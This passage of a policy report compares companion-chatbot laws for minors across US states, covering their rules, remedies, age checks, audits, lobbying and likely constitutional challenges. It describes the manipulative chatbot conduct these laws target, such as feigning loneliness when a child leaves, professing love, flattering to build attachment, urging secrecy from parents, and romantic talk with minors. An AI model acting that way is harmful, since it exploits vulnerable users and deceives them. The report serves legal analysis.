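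Another Oregon rule covers statements that simulate "emotional dependence on the user". It could apply to a greeting such as "I was so lonely all weekend", which Washington's rule on simulated distress may not cover. Oregon also restricts explicit claims to be sentient, meaning able to feel. A chatbot that says "I know I'm an AI, but my love for you is real" isn't claiming to be human, so Washington's rule on such claims might not apply. Washington's rule on romantic bonds probably would, but not if the chatbot spoke of friendship instead.

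The two states also treat guilt differently. Washington's rule concerns feelings of guilt that the chatbot simulates, while Oregon's covers attempts to "arouse guilt or sympathy in the user" when a minor wants to leave. A chatbot that says "I stayed up all night writing this story for you" expresses no distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment, but it could easily make a 12-year-old feel guilty about logging off.

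Oregon's greatest advantage over Washington is in how its law handles a crisis. The law requires operators to provide contact details and a link for the 988 crisis line, but lets them offer users under 25 an accredited youth line instead, where they can get support from other young people. If a user continues to express suicidal thoughts after a referral, the operator's protocol must use "clinical best practices and expertise" to decide what the chatbot does next. The Future of Privacy Forum noted that Oregon doesn't define "additional intervention", so an operator might comply with little more than a second, better-written message. Washington, however, requires no such follow-up.

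Oregon and California are also stricter about harmful replies in one respect. Oregon requires a protocol that "prevents" content encouraging suicide or self-harm, and California requires one "for preventing" self-harm content. Neither clause mentions reasonable measures, the qualification that Washington's House added in February. Washington's rule is more specific about instructions, because it expressly covers content "describing how to commit self-harm".

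Both states require prompts to take a break, but Washington doesn't. California also requires operators to warn all users that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors. A parent who sees that warning while setting up an app might look more closely at the app, though the law doesn't require the operator to explain the risks.

### What an injured family could claim

Washington differs most from the other West Coast states on whether a person can sue over harm that isn't financial. Oregon lets a person sue over a loss of money or property "or other injury in fact", and California requires only "injury in fact". An injury in fact is a real harm to the person suing, financial or not. Courts in both states would still have to decide whether a teenager's distress is enough, but the wording of their laws allows for that possibility. The wording of Washington's Consumer Protection Act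 does not allow a claim based on distress alone.

Suppose a free app simulated romantic interest in a 14-year-old in 30 messages, and her family could prove that the operator hadn't taken reasonable measures to prevent it. Oregon's law doesn't define a violation, as Morgan Lewis and Baker Botts both noted, so the family could claim $1,000 there if a court treated the messages as one violation, or $30,000 if it counted each separately. In Washington, a family that had paid nothing for the app would probably have no claim under the Consumer Protection Act.

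The fixed sum also affects what companies do before anyone sues. Baker Botts compared Oregon's remedy with the one in an Illinois law on biometric data, such as fingerprints and face scans. The Illinois law led to thousands of lawsuits and billions of dollars in settlements. The Future of Privacy Forum thought statutory damages gave people in California and Oregon a stronger incentive to sue. The risk of lawsuits could make operators more careful, or lead them to shut minors out.

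Under New York's law, the attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day, or $450,000 for a violation lasting 30 days. The money goes to a state suicide prevention fund rather than directly to families.

### Who collects the referral figures

Starting July 1, 2027, operators in California must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many referrals they make each year, and the office must post data from those reports on its website. Washington's operators publish their own figures, so a researcher will have to gather them company by company. California's office can also notice more easily if a company fails to report.

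California limits the reports to the number of referrals and a description of the company's protocols, so an operator can't use them to say how many referrals went to minors. Washington sets no yearly deadline, while Oregon gives operators until December 31 to report on the previous calendar year, so the public might not learn about a referral made in January 2027 until almost two years later.

### Errors in the published comparisons

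Several of the comparisons contain mistakes that change how the laws rank. The right-hand column follows the statutes.

| Claim | Who made it | What the laws provide |
|---|---|---|
| Operators in Washington face statutory damages | Future of Privacy Forum; Fisher Phillips | HB 2225 sets no fixed sum; California and Oregon set $1,000 per violation |
| Only Washington exempts educational tools | BakerHostetler | Oregon also exempts software that operates solely for education |
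| Washington has no reporting duty comparable to those of California and Oregon | Gluck | Operators in Washington must publish the previous year's number of referrals |
| Operators in California must publish their number of referrals | BakerHostetler | They report the number to a state office, which publishes the data |
| Washington's rules for minors apply only if the operator knows the user's age | Morgan Lewis | They also apply if the chatbot is directed to minors |
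| Oregon requires hourly reminders for minors and reports to the Oregon Health Authority | Baker Botts | Reminders are due every three hours, and reports go on a public website |

The error about statutory damages matters most because it hides Washington's main weakness, which is that its law doesn't provide them. The Future of Privacy Forum's summary named California and Washington as the states with statutory damages, but the details later in the same analysis correctly named California and Oregon. Gluck's chart has the same contradiction. It also lists Washington as having no comparable requirement in the same row where it quotes the state's duty to publish referrals. Gluck may have meant that Washington doesn't require a separate annual report, which is true.

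The mistake about educational tools makes Washington's law look more lenient than it is. Oregon's exemption lacks Washington's limits on curriculum and companionship, so a chatty tutoring app is more likely to be exempt from Oregon's law.

Baker Botts may have used an earlier draft of Oregon's bill. The firm cited sections 4 and 6, but the final text has only two sections.

### The law that the ranking left out

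BakerHostetler's comparison didn't include New Hampshire, which already had a law on what chatbots may say to children. Plural Policy's *HB 143* (2025) records that the governor signed the law on August 1, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. MultiState's March 2026 map of companion chatbot laws showed New Hampshire as having enacted one.

New Hampshire's law prohibits chatbot communications that encourage a child to engage imminently in sexual conduct, self-harm, suicide, illegal drug or alcohol use, or violent crime, according to Law360's *2025 State AI Laws Expand Liability, Raise Insurance Risks*. A child or parent can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, and the attorney general can also act. The law's official title in New Hampshire General Court's *HB143* (2025) begins with "criminalizing", so the law goes beyond the civil remedies in the other four states. None of those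 four laws specifically mentions drugs, alcohol or violence.

In other ways New Hampshire's law is much narrower. Orrick, another law firm, says it covers services whose "sole purpose" is open-ended AI communication and which "knowingly" direct such a message to a child. An operator could argue that it didn't know what its chatbot would write, or that its assistant has other purposes. The law also targets specific dangerous suggestions, so it offers little protection against a chatbot that slowly makes a child dependent on it. Including New Hampshire would have given BakerHostetler another state with a stronger financial remedy than Washington's, but it wouldn't have overturned the firm's ranking on manipulation.

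### Which meanings of "strongest" held in April 2026

BakerHostetler was right if "strongest" meant restricting the most kinds of harmful behaviour towards minors. No other state in its comparison restricted nearly as many manipulative techniques as Washington, and Washington's list applied to a wider range of products. The firm also had a good case that Washington gave adults the most protection against being deceived about what they were talking to.

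The claim that Washington's protections were the strongest was much weaker for suicidal teenagers, who had more to gain from Oregon's clinical follow-up than from Washington's longer list of conditions to detect. The claim was wrong for teenagers who had lied about their age on a general assistant, and for parents seeking compensation for anything other than lost money.

Washington's protections were also not the strongest if "strongest" meant the protection a child actually had that month. HB 2225 would not take effect for almost nine months, while the weaker laws of California and New York were already in force. Tobey and colleagues counted twelve states with companion chatbot laws by September 1, so there will be many more laws to compare with Washington's by the time it takes effect.

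## Do Washington's protections still lead after the laws passed later in 2026?

Washington no longer has the strongest protections for minors overall. California and New York enacted laws in September and October 2026 that require operators to find out users' ages and restrict more of what a chatbot may do with a child. Connecticut, Colorado and Georgia also went further than Washington on particular points. Washington still leads on a few points, mostly about whether users know they are talking to a machine.

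By September 1, Tobey and colleagues had counted twelve states with companion chatbot laws, not including New Hampshire's narrower one. Three were already in force, and nine take effect in 2027. All twelve require operators to disclose that the chatbot is AI and to have a crisis protocol. Ten add duties for minors, and most of those resemble Washington's, requiring operators to take reasonable measures against sexual content and emotional manipulation once they know, or have reason to know, that a user is a minor. The autumn laws in California and New York didn't add to the count because both states were already in it.

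### California: determine age or protect everyone

California's SB 1119, called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, passed the state Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to *A Victory for Children*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 10. The law replaces the few rules for minors in SB 243, the state's 2025 law, but keeps SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot, so it probably covers general assistants with memory.

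In Washington, an operator that never asks about age may have no duties under section 4 toward a 15-year-old who uses its general assistant. California closed that gap. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires an operator to either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections for children. An operator that bans children must still determine users' ages and publish a description of its method.

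Apps get a user's age range from the user's device. California's Digital Age Assurance Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires operating systems to ask for a user's age during account setup. Apps receive a signal that the user is under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or an adult. Eichen and Leong explain that the law treats a developer who receives the signal as having actual knowledge of the user's age range. If a chatbot runs in a web browser and gets no signal, the operator must meet the standard in the state's 2024 social media law. The attorney general's proposed rules under that law would accept facial age estimation or government identification, but not a user's own statement.

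Suppose the 15-year-old who signed up with an adult birth date lived in California. If her parents had entered her real age on her phone, the app would receive a signal that she was 13 to 15, whatever birth date she typed into it. If she had set up the phone herself with a false age, the signal would be wrong too, because the act doesn't require anyone to verify the age.

The digital rights group EFF considers the act unconstitutional. It objects that every operating system and app store must collect users' ages, and that the system will block young people from lawful speech and services. The signal reveals only an age range, so users probably lose more privacy on websites, where an adult may have to show her face or an identity document to use a chatbot without a child's restrictions. Washington's law requires none of this information, which protects privacy but makes it harder to identify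 the minors the law is supposed to protect.

### Risk assessments and audits

According to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), no other American law requires companion chatbot operators to assess the risks to children and submit to independent audits. From July 1, 2027, an operator must complete the assessment before it releases a new or substantially changed chatbot. The assessment must cover four kinds of harm to children: physical or financial harm, severe psychological or emotional harm, highly offensive intrusions on privacy, and unlawful discrimination. If the operator relies only on public benchmarks, which are standard tests anyone can run, it must justify that choice. The operator must then take measures that reasonably reduce the risks it finds.

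HB 2225 doesn't require any test before a product reaches children.

Existing chatbots must have their first audit by January 1, 2029, and another every two years. The auditor must see all reasonably necessary documents and report on whether the operator followed the law. The operator sends a summary to the attorney general and posts a shorter one on its website. The full report stays confidential, though the attorney general can obtain it for cause. The auditors' independence rules will come from SB 1119 or from other law, depending on whether a separate bill on auditing takes effect. DanvilleSanRamon, a local news site, reported that Newsom signed two bills that same week that set standards for AI auditors.

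Operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from audits until 2032. The exemption will spare start-ups a large expense, but it probably also covers many dedicated companion apps. In De Freitas and colleagues' tests, apps of this kind sent users messages begging them to stay.

### Time limits, memory and parental controls

California also requires protective settings on every child's account that only a parent can change. By default, a child can chat for up to one hour per session and two hours a day, and the chatbot can't send push notifications or draw on past conversations. Operators may turn memory on for users aged 16 and 17 if they have effective controls to stop it from weakening their safeguards, and they can always use information they need to keep a child safe.

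A 15-year-old who starts chatting at 4 pm in Washington gets a reminder at 5 and can carry on until midnight. In California, her session would end at 5 unless a parent had changed the limit. Neither law defines a continuous session, but California's daily cap stops her from gaining much by taking ten-minute breaks. She could still switch to another company's chatbot, because the cap covers only the chatbots one operator controls.

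The memory rule may matter more than the time limits. A companion chatbot that can't recall Monday's conversation can't ask about it on Wednesday, so it is much harder for a child to feel that they share a history.

Parents can adjust each setting and can block access completely for a child under 16. If no parent's account is linked, the defaults stay locked. A 17-year-old whose parents never link an account would be limited to two hours a day on a general assistant, even during exams. TechNet, a trade association, raised this problem with legislators, arguing that limits suited to a companion app were wrong for a productivity tool that an older teenager uses for school, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 1119* (2026). The limit may rarely affect such students, since OpenAI says teenagers use ChatGPT for less than 15 minutes a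 day, but it would affect heavy users of role-play apps far more.

### When an operator must alert a parent

If an operator determines that a child is in credible and imminent danger of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a linked parent, give the child a streamlined way to connect directly with the 988 crisis line or an equivalent, or do both. An operator that notifies a parent must tell the child it is doing so, and it may not choose this option if notifying the parent would risk serious harm to the child. The Office of Senator Steve Padilla said operators must notify a parent in these cases, but the text lets them choose the crisis line instead.

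The late June version of the bill was stricter. It would have required notice to a linked parent within 12 hours if the account showed a substantial risk that the child would suffer any of the four harms. Many more families would have received alerts, and many more of them would have been false alarms.

An operator does have to notify a parent, where practicable, once it knows that a child has died or seriously harmed themselves based on the child's conversations with the chatbot. This rule has no exception for a dangerous parent. If Amara, the test persona with an abusive father, survived a suicide attempt, an operator that wanted to avoid telling him would have to argue that doing so wasn't "practicable".

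The operator must also preserve conversations that indicate serious self-harm or a risk of it for at least three years after such an event or an alert to a parent. Washington has no similar rule, so a family there might find that the most important evidence no longer exists.

### What a chatbot may not say or sell to a child

California now requires reasonable measures against 14 kinds of behaviour towards children, and the list overlaps heavily with Washington's. Both laws restrict romance, attempts to discourage breaks, and requests for money to keep a relationship going. California adds claims to be conscious or capable of emotion (such as "I know I'm an AI, but my love for you is real"), claims to understand the child through a special relationship, encouragement to rely on the chatbot for emotional support, and attempts to diagnose or treat the child.

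Two differences in wording favour families in California. Washington's rule on excessive praise covers only praise "designed to" create attachment or prolong use, while California's covers flattery out of proportion to the context, whatever its purpose. California also expressly allows a chatbot to give a child age-appropriate information about abuse and neglect, an exception that Washington's secrecy rule lacks.

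HB 2225 has no counterpart to California's advertising rules. Under those rules, an operator can't use personal information from a chat to target advertisements at a child. It can show labelled, age-appropriate advertisements based on an interest in goods that the child expresses during the session. A girl who asks about running shoes may see an advertisement for them, but if she writes that she hates her body, the operator can't use that to sell her a diet plan. The operator also can't sell personal information gathered through the chatbot, which would matter in a bankruptcy like Character.AI's.

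### What families in California can recover

California lets families sue over the harm that Washington's Consumer Protection Act leaves out. A child who suffers actual harm, or a parent acting for the child, can sue for damages if the operator broke the rules on crises, safeguards, default settings, AI notices or harmful outputs. Emotional harm counts if it amounts to serious emotional distress, and the family can sue even if it never paid for anything.

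California's new law is less favorable to small financial claims than Washington's. SB 1119 requires a purely financial loss to exceed $1,000, so a father who spent $120 on a year's subscription couldn't sue under it. In Washington, he might recover up to $360. California's new chapter also doesn't offer $1,000 per violation. That sum is still available for violations of what remains of SB 243, but the legislature removed that law's rules for known minors. California families now have more rules to rely on, but they must prove real harm to claim damages when a company breaks them.

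Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 per affected child for each intentional one. For a single violation affecting 1,000 children, the maximum would be $5 million if it was negligent and $15 million if it was intentional. Washington's basic maximum would be $7.5 million if a court counted 1,000 violations.

### Why OpenAI supported the law

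OpenAI backed the law even though it is named after a boy whose family is suing the company. In a letter to Newsom on August 28, OpenAI (2026) said it strongly supported the bill, including the audits and the duty to determine age. It argued that ChatGPT for Teens already provided many of the protections. It also praised legislators for preserving responsible uses of memory, which it said helps ChatGPT recognise worrying patterns over time.

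The company had helped to shape the framework. Earlier in 2026, it proposed a ballot measure on chatbots and children with Common Sense Media, but they halted the campaign after child safety groups and others criticised it. Children Now, an advocacy group, said the measure contained "numerous loopholes". According to the committee's analysis, SB 1119 builds on that proposal, which makes the company's support less surprising.

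Legislators narrowed families' right to sue on the same day that OpenAI sent its letter. The June version let families seek punitive damages and set no minimum loss, while the final text has the $1,000 threshold and doesn't mention punitive damages. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom*, citing Politico, reported that OpenAI's chief executive had tried to speak to the governor the week of the changes. A person familiar with the matter denied that the two men spoke directly, and Gizmodo said it was unclear whether Altman had influenced the changes.

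### New York's ban on simulated relationships

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a second chatbot law on October 28, and it takes effect on the same day as Washington's. It bars operators from offering minors twelve "unsafe" features. New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) goes further than Washington's law in three ways.

It covers more products because it includes any generative AI system that converses in ordinary language and gives ongoing, adaptive answers, even if the system can't sustain a relationship. The exemptions for customer service and research apply only if the chatbot can't respond on other topics.

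It also treats users as possible minors until the operator has checked their age. An operator may offer the listed features only to a user who isn't a known minor and whose age it has determined by an approved method. The operator can accept a user's word that she is 15, but not that she is 21. It must offer more than one method, including one that doesn't need government identification or that keeps the user anonymous, and must generally delete the information it collects for the check immediately afterwards.

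The largest difference is that Washington restricts techniques that start or prolong an emotional relationship, while New York forbids any output that even implies the chatbot has a personal relationship with a minor. New York also bans flattery, emotional appeals, personal opinions and unsolicited questions about feelings. Its law requires more than reasonable measures, so having a good filter isn't by itself a defense. New York's attorney general can add to the banned features by regulation and seek up to $25,000 per violation, but the law creates no private right of action.

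Such broad wording will catch some harmless behaviour. A homework assistant that tells a student "I prefer your second paragraph" is arguably giving a personal opinion, and one that calls itself the student's chemistry tutor may be claiming a professional relationship. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum said in ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) that it was unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

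New York's memory rule could make it harder to notice that a child is suicidal. The chatbot can't use information about a minor's health, well-being or personal life from an earlier session, or from more than 12 hours before. It could miss warning signs spread over several days, like those of the girl who quit her swim team and gave away her jacket. The rule has no exception like California's, which lets an operator connect such messages to keep a child safe. The ban on unsolicited emotional questions could also discourage operators from letting a chatbot ask whether she is safe, though an operator could argue that the question directly answers what she wrote.

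New York's measure has replaced Washington's as the one called "strongest". ABC News reported that Jim Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, ranked it above every other state's AI safety legislation for children. Gluck was more careful, telling LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that the California and New York measures were the most comprehensive to date. She contrasted California's assessments, audits and parental controls with New York's categorical bans.

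### Connecticut: what a chatbot is capable of doing

Tobey and colleagues explain that Connecticut's law forbids offering a companion chatbot to minors if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. When they wrote in September, the law's list of harmful interactions was broader than any other state's. It includes offering mental health services, with narrow exceptions.

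In Washington, an operator whose chatbot seduces a 14-year-old can argue that it built good filters and one failed. In Connecticut, the filters would help only if they made the behaviour unforeseeable. That is much harder to show, because language models are unpredictable and every large operator knows that users sometimes get past safeguards.

Taken literally, Connecticut's rule might keep minors off almost every capable chatbot. In 2025, Newsom vetoed a California bill with the same design because he thought it could "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use. A court could avoid that result by holding that a remote possibility isn't reasonably foreseeable. Until then, a cautious company may decide that it's safer to exclude Connecticut's teenagers than to try to prove what its chatbot can't do.

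### Colorado and Georgia: estimating age

Colorado and Georgia, unlike Washington, require operators to use "commercially reasonable" methods to estimate users' ages. Georgia requires this only where estimation is proportionate to the risk that a user will reach features that may generate sexually explicit content. An erotic role-play app would almost certainly have to estimate ages there, but a homework assistant with strong filters might not. Colorado's duty covers any publicly available conversational AI service, according to Eichen and Leong. They expected largely the same methods to satisfy Colorado and California, which should make compliance cheaper for companies that operate in both.

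Both states also require more follow-up on a crisis than Washington does. The protocols they mandate must include a way to escalate the response when a user shows repeated or severe signs of crisis.

Colorado's proposed rules may help clarify how much effort counts as "reasonable measures", which Washington's legislature left open. Colorado's attorney general proposed the rules on August 11 and invited comments until October 26. They list what the office would consider, including which safeguards were available, how well they worked, and whether the operator tested and monitored its product, fixed problems and kept records. For explicit sexual content, Colorado's statute requires "technically feasible measures", which could mean an operator must use an effective filter even if it is expensive.

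The proposal doesn't bind Washington's courts. But Washington's law uses the same phrase and the state's attorney general has no duty to explain it, so lawyers on both sides are likely to cite Colorado's list.

### Google and the bills in other states

Some of the spring's bills were so similar that journalists asked who had written them. In March 2026, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* examined bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska. All six resembled Oregon's SB 1546, but with changes that favoured companies. Five exempted chatbots built into another service, which could have left out popular chatbots from companies such as Google and Meta. The bills also limited lawsuits, in some cases leaving enforcement to the attorney general alone, and used narrower tests of when an operator had to treat a user as a minor.

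Google had publicly supported the bills in Arizona, Hawaii and Nebraska, and a representative suggested changes to Hawaii's text at a March 18 hearing. The company didn't respond to Transformer's questions about the exemptions or its role. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, said he had seen no model bill but that Google had been "consistent on what they want to see". In a later investigation, NPR said in its headline that Google was drafting chatbot laws around the country, and reported that some of the enacted laws exempt most of the popular chatbots.

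Marjorie Connolly of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, described a familiar lobbying method to Transformer. She said lobbyists supply the text of bills and then use other groups to create an appearance of local support. When New York's legislature passed its bill in June, The Tech Oversight Project (2026) stressed that it was written by legislators, the attorney general and children's advocates, "not by the industry it regulates".

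Similar wording shows that the bills had a common source, but not that Google wrote every clause. The drafts also changed. By September, five of the six states had companion chatbot laws. Colorado's and Georgia's included the duty to estimate age, which is stricter than anything in HB 2225.

There is no sign that Google drafted Washington's law. Transformer didn't name Washington, and HB 2225 has no exemption for a chatbot inside another service. It also allows private lawsuits, though only over lost money or property, and protects users of any chatbot directed to minors even if the operator doesn't know their ages. Legislators did remove wording that CCIA, whose members include Google, had criticised, but Jon Pincus had objected to some of it too, so the change doesn't show whose argument persuaded them.

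### Where Washington leads and where others have passed it

This table compares HB 2225 with the newer laws, except where it names Oregon.

| Subject | Who goes furthest | How Washington compares |
|---|---|---|
| Telling all users that the chatbot isn't human | Washington | Notices every three hours and measures against claims to be human, for adults too |
| Reminders for minors | Washington | Every hour; California says only "periodically" |
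| Flirtation and innuendo with minors | Washington | "Suggestive dialogue"; California's rule covers obscene and abuse material, and New York's covers explicit conduct |
| Finding out who is a minor | California and New York | No duty to check |
| Simulated relationships | New York | Restricts emotional relationships, through reasonable measures |
| Time limits, memory and parental controls | California | None |
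| Testing and audits | California | None required |
| Response to a continuing crisis | Oregon, Colorado and Georgia | One referral is enough |
| Compensation for emotional harm | Oregon and California | Only lost money or property counts |

Washington's clearest lead is its duty to stop chatbots from telling any user that they are human. Tobey and colleagues found that several other states impose this duty only for minors. New York's new ban will also protect adults who haven't proved their age, but operators can still let verified adults use a chatbot that claims to be human. Washington's broader rule also helps teenagers, because it still protects a 16-year-old who passes as an adult.

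Washington's hourly reminder is a smaller advantage than it was in spring, because California's default settings end a child's session after an hour. That interrupts a long conversation more than a notice the child can dismiss. Washington's lead on sexual content has also narrowed, since California restricts simulated romantic interest and New York bans implied personal relationships. Washington's rule is still the simplest to apply when a chatbot makes a flirtatious remark without posing as a romantic partner.

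Washington also still has the most specific rule against a chatbot acting hurt when a child tries to leave. California's ban on discouraging breaks would probably cover "Please don't go", but a family there would have to explain why a sad goodbye discourages a break. Washington's list of manipulative techniques, unlike California's, doesn't exclude techniques it fails to name. New York's attorney general can add to that state's list by regulation.

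Washington will protect minors better than California does for the first half of 2027. California's SB 1119 takes effect on January 1 and removes the state's existing rules for known minors, including the three-hour reminders and the limits on sexual content, but most of the replacements don't start until July 1. Until then, the enacted text leaves California with only its general notice, its suicide protocol and a few other duties from SB 243, while all of HB 2225 will be in force in Washington.

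## Could a court or Congress block the law?

Either could block the law, but neither had done so by early December 2026. No lawsuit against HB 2225 or any other state's companion chatbot law had been publicly reported. If someone sues, a court is more likely to strike down individual safeguards than the whole law. The limit on "suggestive dialogue" and some of the rules on manipulative engagement techniques are the most vulnerable. The main bill in Congress on chatbots and minors would leave stricter state laws in place.

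### Who might sue, and when

The most likely challenger is NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and TikTok. In November 2026 it sued New York over warning labels (Foster, 2026, *NetChoice Sues New York*). It also challenged children's online laws in New York and Vermont, according to *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws* (Dickerson, 2026).

To stop HB 2225 before January 1, a challenger would need a preliminary injunction, a court order that suspends a law while the case continues. Waiting to sue may hurt its chances. In September a federal judge refused to block Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification" tools, which Elon Musk's company xAI had challenged. Techdirt's *Judge* (2026) criticised the judge for counting xAI's delay of almost three months against the company. A company that sued over HB 2225 in December would have waited more than eight months. It could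 still sue later, or argue in its defence that the law is unconstitutional if the attorney general or a customer sued it.

Trade groups usually bring a facial challenge, which asks a court to block a law in all its uses. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court made this harder by requiring courts to weigh a law's unconstitutional uses against its legitimate ones. Mike Masnick, Techdirt's editor, described a Florida judge who found a social media law "literally impossible" to obey but still sent the case to trial because of *Moody*. HB 2225 covers homework assistants, role-play apps and many products in between, so a challenger would have to account for many uses.

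### Is a chatbot's output speech?

The First Amendment limits the government's power over speech, so the state's simplest defence is that a chatbot's output isn't speech. The best-known ruling on this question is in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the case over Sewell Setzer's death. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway declined to hold, at that early stage, that Character.AI's output was speech, because the company hadn't explained why words strung together by a language model should qualify. She accepted that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech. The case settled before an appeals court could review the question.

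An operator would argue that its staff shape what the chatbot says through training and instructions, much as a studio shapes a video game. The Supreme Court held in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) that video games are protected speech and that minors have speech rights too. The state could answer that nobody at the company chose, or even knew of, the sentence a child read. Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that handing decisions to AI might weaken their link to a person's protected expression.

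A court will probably assume that the First Amendment applies to some extent, because users read and write ordinary language for ordinary purposes. The outcome would then depend on how strictly the court examines each rule.

### How strictly would a court examine the rules?

*The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026), a Congressional Research Service analysis, sets out the tests courts apply to online safety laws.

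| Test | When it usually applies | What the law must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | The rule restricts speech because of its content | It serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means |
| Intermediate scrutiny | The rule is content-neutral or affects only commercial speech | It serves an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary |
| Lenient disclosure test | A business must state plain, uncontroversial facts about its product | It is reasonably related to a sufficient interest and isn't unduly burdensome |
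| Rational basis | The rule doesn't restrict protected speech | Any plausible reason supports it |

A rule depends on content if someone has to read the message to know whether the rule applies. Washington's rule on excessive praise depends on content, unlike California's two-hour daily limit, which applies whatever the chatbot says. Washington would therefore have to defend its rule under strict scrutiny or persuade the court that the rule regulates commerce or product design.

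Strict scrutiny is hard to survive. In *Brown*, California lost its ban on selling violent video games to minors partly because its research didn't prove that the games caused harm. HB 2225's findings cite no study, so Washington's lawyers would have to bring their own evidence. Much of the best research on manipulative chatbots involved adults. The lawyers could point to the legislature's finding that chatbots, unlike video games, can imitate affection and intimacy.

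Courts have disagreed about laws that limit minors' access to social media. A federal judge blocked Virginia's law in February 2026 (Bissell, *Court Hits Pause on Virginia's Social Media Restrictions for Minors*). In June, a federal appeals court upheld Ohio's, a ruling that Techdirt's Masnick and Gellis attributed to "moral panic". HB 2225 is easier to defend on this point because it doesn't require age checks or parental consent and doesn't keep any teenager from using a chatbot.

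### The notices

The notice that a chatbot isn't human is probably the safest part of the law. Nobody disputes that fact, so a court could well apply the lenient disclosure test. Laws requiring social media warnings about mental health differ because companies dispute what the warnings say. NetChoice (2026) argues in its complaint against Minnesota's warnings that a state can't make private companies deliver its preferred message, and notes that a judge blocked a similar Colorado law. Colorado has appealed. NetChoice has made the same argument in California, according to Law360's *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law*.

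An operator would have a better chance arguing that the required notice is too burdensome. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose rulings bind federal judges in Washington, blocked San Francisco's health warning on soft drink advertisements because the city hadn't shown that the warning needed to fill 20% of each ad. The operator of a role-play app could argue that hourly interruptions spoil a story for teenagers who already know the character is artificial, and cite the experiments in which AI labels changed nothing. The state could reply that the notice takes a moment and that the operator chooses the wording.

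The duty to stop chatbots from claiming to be human is more vulnerable to a legal challenge because it has no exception for fiction. A court could protect such claims when a fictional character makes them and still enforce the rule when a user sincerely asks whether the chatbot is human.

### Sexual content

States have the most power when they restrict minors' access to sexual material. Since 1968 the Supreme Court has let them restrict material that is obscene for minors, even if adults may see it. In 2025 the Court applied only intermediate scrutiny when it upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to check ages.

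Washington's rule covers more than material that is obscene for minors. Under the standard definition, which a federal bill printed in the Congressional Record (2026) uses, such material must appeal to a prurient (unhealthy sexual) interest, be patently offensive for minors, and lack serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value for them. HB 2225 has none of these limits. In *Powell's Books v. Kroger* (2010), the Ninth Circuit struck down Oregon laws against giving minors sexually explicit material because the laws covered works that weren't obscene for minors. An operator would cite that case and argue that Washington's rule likewise covers novels and sex education.

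Washington's best answer is that a chatbot, unlike a novel, addresses one particular child. A chatbot that tells a 14-year-old it can't stop looking at her body is more like an adult grooming her than like a book. The rule also burdens adults little, because it applies only to users known to be minors and to chatbots directed to minors. This argument should protect much of the limit on explicit content, but it may not save the limit on "suggestive dialogue", which also covers mild flirting between fictional characters.

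### The manipulation bans

A court could block these rules, as a federal judge did in December 2025 with Arkansas's ban on social media features that companies know can cause harm. The judge found that the ban probably prohibited "a substantial amount of protected speech", according to Bloomberg Law's *Arkansas Social Media Safety Law Blocked in Another Win for Tech* (2025). Washington's law is more specific, but several of its examples of banned techniques depend on what the chatbot says. A challenger could also argue that time limits or parental controls would restrict less speech. Calling the techniques "conduct" may not help the state, because in *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) the Supreme Court applied the First Amendment to what a therapist says to a client.

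The state would argue that the techniques are sales tactics, and the government can ban misleading commercial speech outright. A chatbot that says "I'll be all alone again" is making a false statement that keeps a customer using the product. This argument is strongest for the rule on spending and reasonably strong for simulated distress when a user says goodbye. It is weakest for secrecy, because advice to hide a failed test from a parent doesn't sell anything.

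Washington could also defend some of the rules as limits on design. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit let California enforce most of its restrictions on "addictive" feeds for minors, but it blocked a rule on displaying like counts because that rule depended on content. In March 2026 the same court overturned large parts of an order blocking California's children's design code, according to Bloomberg Law's *NetChoice's Internet Law Win Hits Roadblock* (2026). A ban on daily notifications or on levels that unlock "intimacy" would fit the design argument better than a ban on compliments.

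### The crisis protocol

The duty to detect suicidal users and give them a hotline number has a good chance of surviving a court challenge. An operator could call the referral compelled speech and cite *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), in which the Supreme Court ruled against a California law that required pregnancy clinics to advertise state services, including abortion. Those clinics opposed abortion, but a chatbot company has no comparable objection to a crisis line. The state also has a very strong interest in preventing suicide.

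The rule against content "encouraging or describing how to commit self-harm" is harder to defend because it also covers adults. Minnesota's supreme court considered a similar question in *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014), about a man who posed as a suicidal nurse online and urged strangers to kill themselves. The court struck down the state's bans on advising and encouraging suicide but upheld its ban on assisting, which can include speech that enables a particular person's death. The ruling doesn't bind Washington's courts, but by its reasoning, the state would find it easier to defend applying the rule to instructions given to a suicidal user than to a general discussion of methods in a history of medicine.

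Operators may also object to publishing their protocols. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that made social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech and extremism, because the law required them to take positions on controversial subjects. Operators don't take a position by reporting a yearly count of referrals, though they come a little closer to doing so if they describe in detail what they treat as self-harm.

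### When vague wording becomes unconstitutional

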